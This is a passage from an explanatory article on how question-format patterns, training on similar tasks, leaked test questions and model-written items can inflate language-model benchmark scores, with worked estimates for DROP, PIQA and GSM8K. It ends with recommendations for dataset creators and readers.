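| 0 | 73.1 | 8.2 | 81.1 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.08 | 74.2 | 7.1 | 82.0 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | 75.8 | 5.4 | 83.3 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.32 | 77.5 | 3.8 | 84.6 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.60 | 81.3 | 0 | 87.7 | 0 | 6.4 |
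| 0.80 | 84.0 | −2.7 | 89.9 | −2.2 | 5.9 |

The value 0.08 comes from about 4 questions out of 50. Even if all 50 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 19%, which puts T5-base's overestimation between 5.6 and 7.7 points. Sampling error in the gap adds a standard error of about 0.9 points. The 1.4-point effect on the model comparison is even less certain because the reduction in the gap could be due to chance.

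Parmar and colleagues acknowledge that the natural mix of questions is hard to determine, and know of no datasets of naturally occurring complex questions to compare with. Choosing q also requires deciding what the benchmark is for. Someone building a tool that identifies characters in film plots might expect half of all questions to ask for a name. For that use, the T5-base score would be only 1.4 points too high.

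### Models that developers do not fine-tune on the benchmark

Developers now usually test a model by prompting it, without fine-tuning it on the benchmark's training set. The formula still applies, because the test set has the same mix of questions and the model still has a gap between its scores on them. But that gap may differ from T5's, because it depends on the question forms in the model's pretraining and post-training data, which outsiders seldom see.

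Tülu 3 is an exception because its developers published its post-training data, so Murray and colleagues could find out why it sometimes answers formally worded prompts with unwanted computer code. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. They could also link the model's losses on restyled BIG-Bench questions to particular training examples. Researchers can measure such losses in a closed model but can only guess at their source.

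The form of a test can affect comparisons between models even when none of them has seen the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise, and α is how fast it rises after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

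Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths problems before testing it on GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose advantage became small and statistically insignificant. The researchers conclude that this advantage had come mostly from more training on tasks like those in the tests.

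Their results on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are more informative about the effect of question format. The newer models had no clear advantage when the test compared the probabilities a model gave to the text of each answer. They scored higher than the older models when the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at lettered multiple-choice questions in general. The GSM8K result is weaker evidence about format, because a model trained on 600,000 maths problems learns mathematics as well as the form of the test.

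Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend fine-tuning all models on the same task data before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer because every model becomes familiar with the test's form, but it does not correct the scores for the mix of questions, since p would still differ from q.

### Freshly written and reworded tests

Researchers who can't inspect the training data can write new questions instead. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known early example, GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school maths problems that people wrote to match GSM8K. Some models, including several from the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

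The new problems were no harder for people, who solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes. Models that assigned a higher probability to the original test questions tended to have larger score drops on the new ones, which suggests that some had memorised parts of GSM8K. But Mistral Large's score did not drop, although the scores of smaller Mistral models did. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral protected only its largest model from test data, so they favour the explanation that stronger models can solve new problems even after seeing the old ones.

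However, GSM1k is a poor test of instruction bias. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems before writing new ones, so the wording may have carried over, as it did in Quoref. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. A model that had learned GSM8K's style but none of its answers would have scored just as well on GSM1k.

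Rewording the questions tests style more directly. The results from 2025 and 2026 give no clear answer on whether stronger models lose less. In a test of 34 models, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found very few that did better on paraphrases than on the original questions. A revised version of *Brittlebench* reports losses for six multiple-choice benchmarks, and most of the models in it lost little from paraphrasing:

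| Model | Loss from paraphrasing (%) | Loss from typos and similar changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 0.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Each figure is the loss under the most harmful change of its kind, either paraphrasing or typos, averaged over the benchmarks. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models lost slightly less from both. Llama 3.1 lost nothing from paraphrasing at either size, and its larger version lost less from typos. Across families, stronger models did not always lose less, since GPT-5 had the largest loss from paraphrasing. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the result may not hold for its usual settings.

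The losses may also be small because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. The researchers note that a language model may make questions easier by standardising their language. If so, the paraphrased questions would be in a different style that is also familiar to the models being tested.

Models trained for a particular kind of test seem to lose more. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) rewrote each task description in a benchmark of code for designing computer chips in four new versions. CodeV, a model fine-tuned for such tasks, lost 9.6%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek lost only a little, and Llama improved by up to 6.1%. This would make sense if fine-tuning tied CodeV to the usual form of a description, but CodeV is only one model.

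Coding agents show a similar weakness when the task itself changes. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The stronger model fell 2.5 points more, but with 89 tasks that difference could easily be chance. The changes may also have made some tasks harder.

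The paper separates two explanations for such drops. In "benchmaxxing", developers optimise a model for a benchmark without using the test questions, for instance by training it on similar examples. In "benchleaking", the test questions enter the training data. Instruction bias is closer to benchmaxxing in its effect, since the model is trained on examples in the same form as the test, but it can happen without anyone intending it.

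A model's average accuracy over many wordings is more useful to a reader than its worst case. The best and worst cases that Thakur and colleagues measured are often far apart, and neither predicts how a model would do on a typical question. Faghih and colleagues propose reporting all three figures: the share of questions a model gets right in every wording, its average accuracy over wordings, and the share it gets right in at least one.

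The average also adjusts for the mix of question forms, replacing the benchmark's p with the mix that the paraphrasing produces. It is therefore an improvement only if the paraphrases are closer to how people would ask than the original questions are.

### DROP, PIQA and Quoref today

At least three of the 14 datasets that Parmar and colleagues examined are still in use. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four recent base models from Chinese developers on 20 benchmarks, including DROP, PIQA and WinoGrande. It did not include Quoref, which had the largest gap in points for T5-base.

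The four base models scored between 68.4 and 70.1 on DROP with five solved examples in the prompt. NumNet+, a far smaller model fine-tuned on DROP's training set, scored about 77 on the two groups of questions combined. The comparison is rough, because the base models had to answer without working through the problem and the scoring may differ, but it shows how much a model can gain from training on a benchmark's own questions. Current assistants that reason before answering should do much better than the base models. o3-mini, from early 2025, scored 84.3 on a selection of DROP questions.

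On PIQA, the base models scored between 93.3% and 96.2%, which leaves little room for overestimation. The largest error possible would occur if a model got every pattern question right and made all its mistakes on the others, and if the intended task contained no pattern questions. For a score S, it would be:

largest possible overestimation = p × (100 − S) / (1 − p)

PIQA's pattern share is 42.9%, so the calculation gives a maximum error of 3 to 5 points across the four models. On DROP, it allows an error of about 50 points, which is too large to be a useful limit.

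Leaked questions are now a larger problem than wording on some benchmarks. To detect them, the researchers let each model keep writing after answering a question and checked whether it produced other test questions and their answers word for word. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K this way. Its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2% if every leaked question counts as wrong, but that is too harsh because the model could probably have solved many of them anyway.

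The models reproduced only 1.9% to 3.3% of DROP and none of PIQA. The absence of matches gives no reason to attribute the high PIQA scores to memorised questions, though it doesn't prove that the training data excluded them.

### Questions written by language models

Nearly a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed contain items generated by a language model. Like crowdworkers, a model usually works from examples and can imitate them, although it lacks one of their reasons for copying because it doesn't get tired or earn more per hour by hurrying.

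*BARE* (2025) compared data written by the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The base model's output was more varied in every subject area except one, where it copied phrases from the examples in its prompt. The instruction-trained model's 500 newsgroup posts covered only 14 of the 20 topics.

Copying can also build up when a model uses its own earlier questions as examples. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) notes that this may make a benchmark too uniform. To counter this, its method generates five candidates each time and keeps the one whose word frequencies differ most from those of the examples.

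Other results are more encouraging. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found that most models wrote questions about as varied as those written by people, although GPT-4.1 and some other capable models wrote less varied ones. *InfoSynth* (2026) produced programming problems more varied than the ones it started from. But checking and filtering the problems made them less novel, which suggests that quality control can favour familiar items.

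These studies mostly measure variety by how similar whole texts are in meaning or topic. A set of questions on a hundred different subjects could score well even if every question began with "How many". A count of question forms before and after generation, like the one Parmar and colleagues made for crowdworkers, would be better evidence.

Model-written questions can also distort scores by being easier. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of DROP and of CondaQA, a benchmark about negation. Prompts based on the crowdworkers' instructions produced many invalid questions. For DROP, they eventually gave the model an example of each of nine kinds of reasoning, asked for a question of each kind and filtered the results. In a sample of 100, 88.7% were valid.

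Five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the human-written ones. Their ranking stayed the same on DROP, but on CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last to first. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated questions may contain systematic patterns or lack the creativity of the human-written ones, but they did not measure diversity. Their filtering may also explain part of the difference, because they kept a generated question only if at least two of three people agreed on the answer.

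### What dataset creators and readers can do

Parmar and colleagues make three recommendations. The first is to give question writers more varied instructions. Dataset creators could include many sample items, have a language model rephrase them, or keep a growing pool of varied questions and show each writer a different random selection. Several of the datasets with many sample items still had a high pattern share, so adding more samples of the same form won't help. A growing pool has a similar weakness because, if the first writers copy one form, later writers will see it unless the creators select for variety.

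They also recommend checking for word patterns during collection and comparing them with the sample items. Creators can then change the samples before one pattern dominates, which is much less work than replacing thousands of finished questions. Readers can't change the samples, but they can run the same count on a public test set. A simple text search gives p for a phrase like "What is the name".

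The third recommendation, to check whether a model's performance varies with the patterns in the questions, is the most useful for readers. This check requires results for individual questions, because a gap isn't visible in a single overall score. A reader who can run the model can produce these results, split them by question form and multiply the gap by p − q for a range of plausible values of q. The choice of q hardly matters when the gap is close to zero. If two models have similar gaps, the difference between their scores is reliable even if both scores are too high.

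The test set has to be large enough to measure the gap reliably. With 400 questions in each group and scores of about 80%, the standard error of the gap is 2.8 points, so a gap of less than about 5.5 points could be due to chance. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, a 5.5-point gap would mean that the benchmark overestimates performance by almost 3 points, which is more than the difference between many pairs of competing models.
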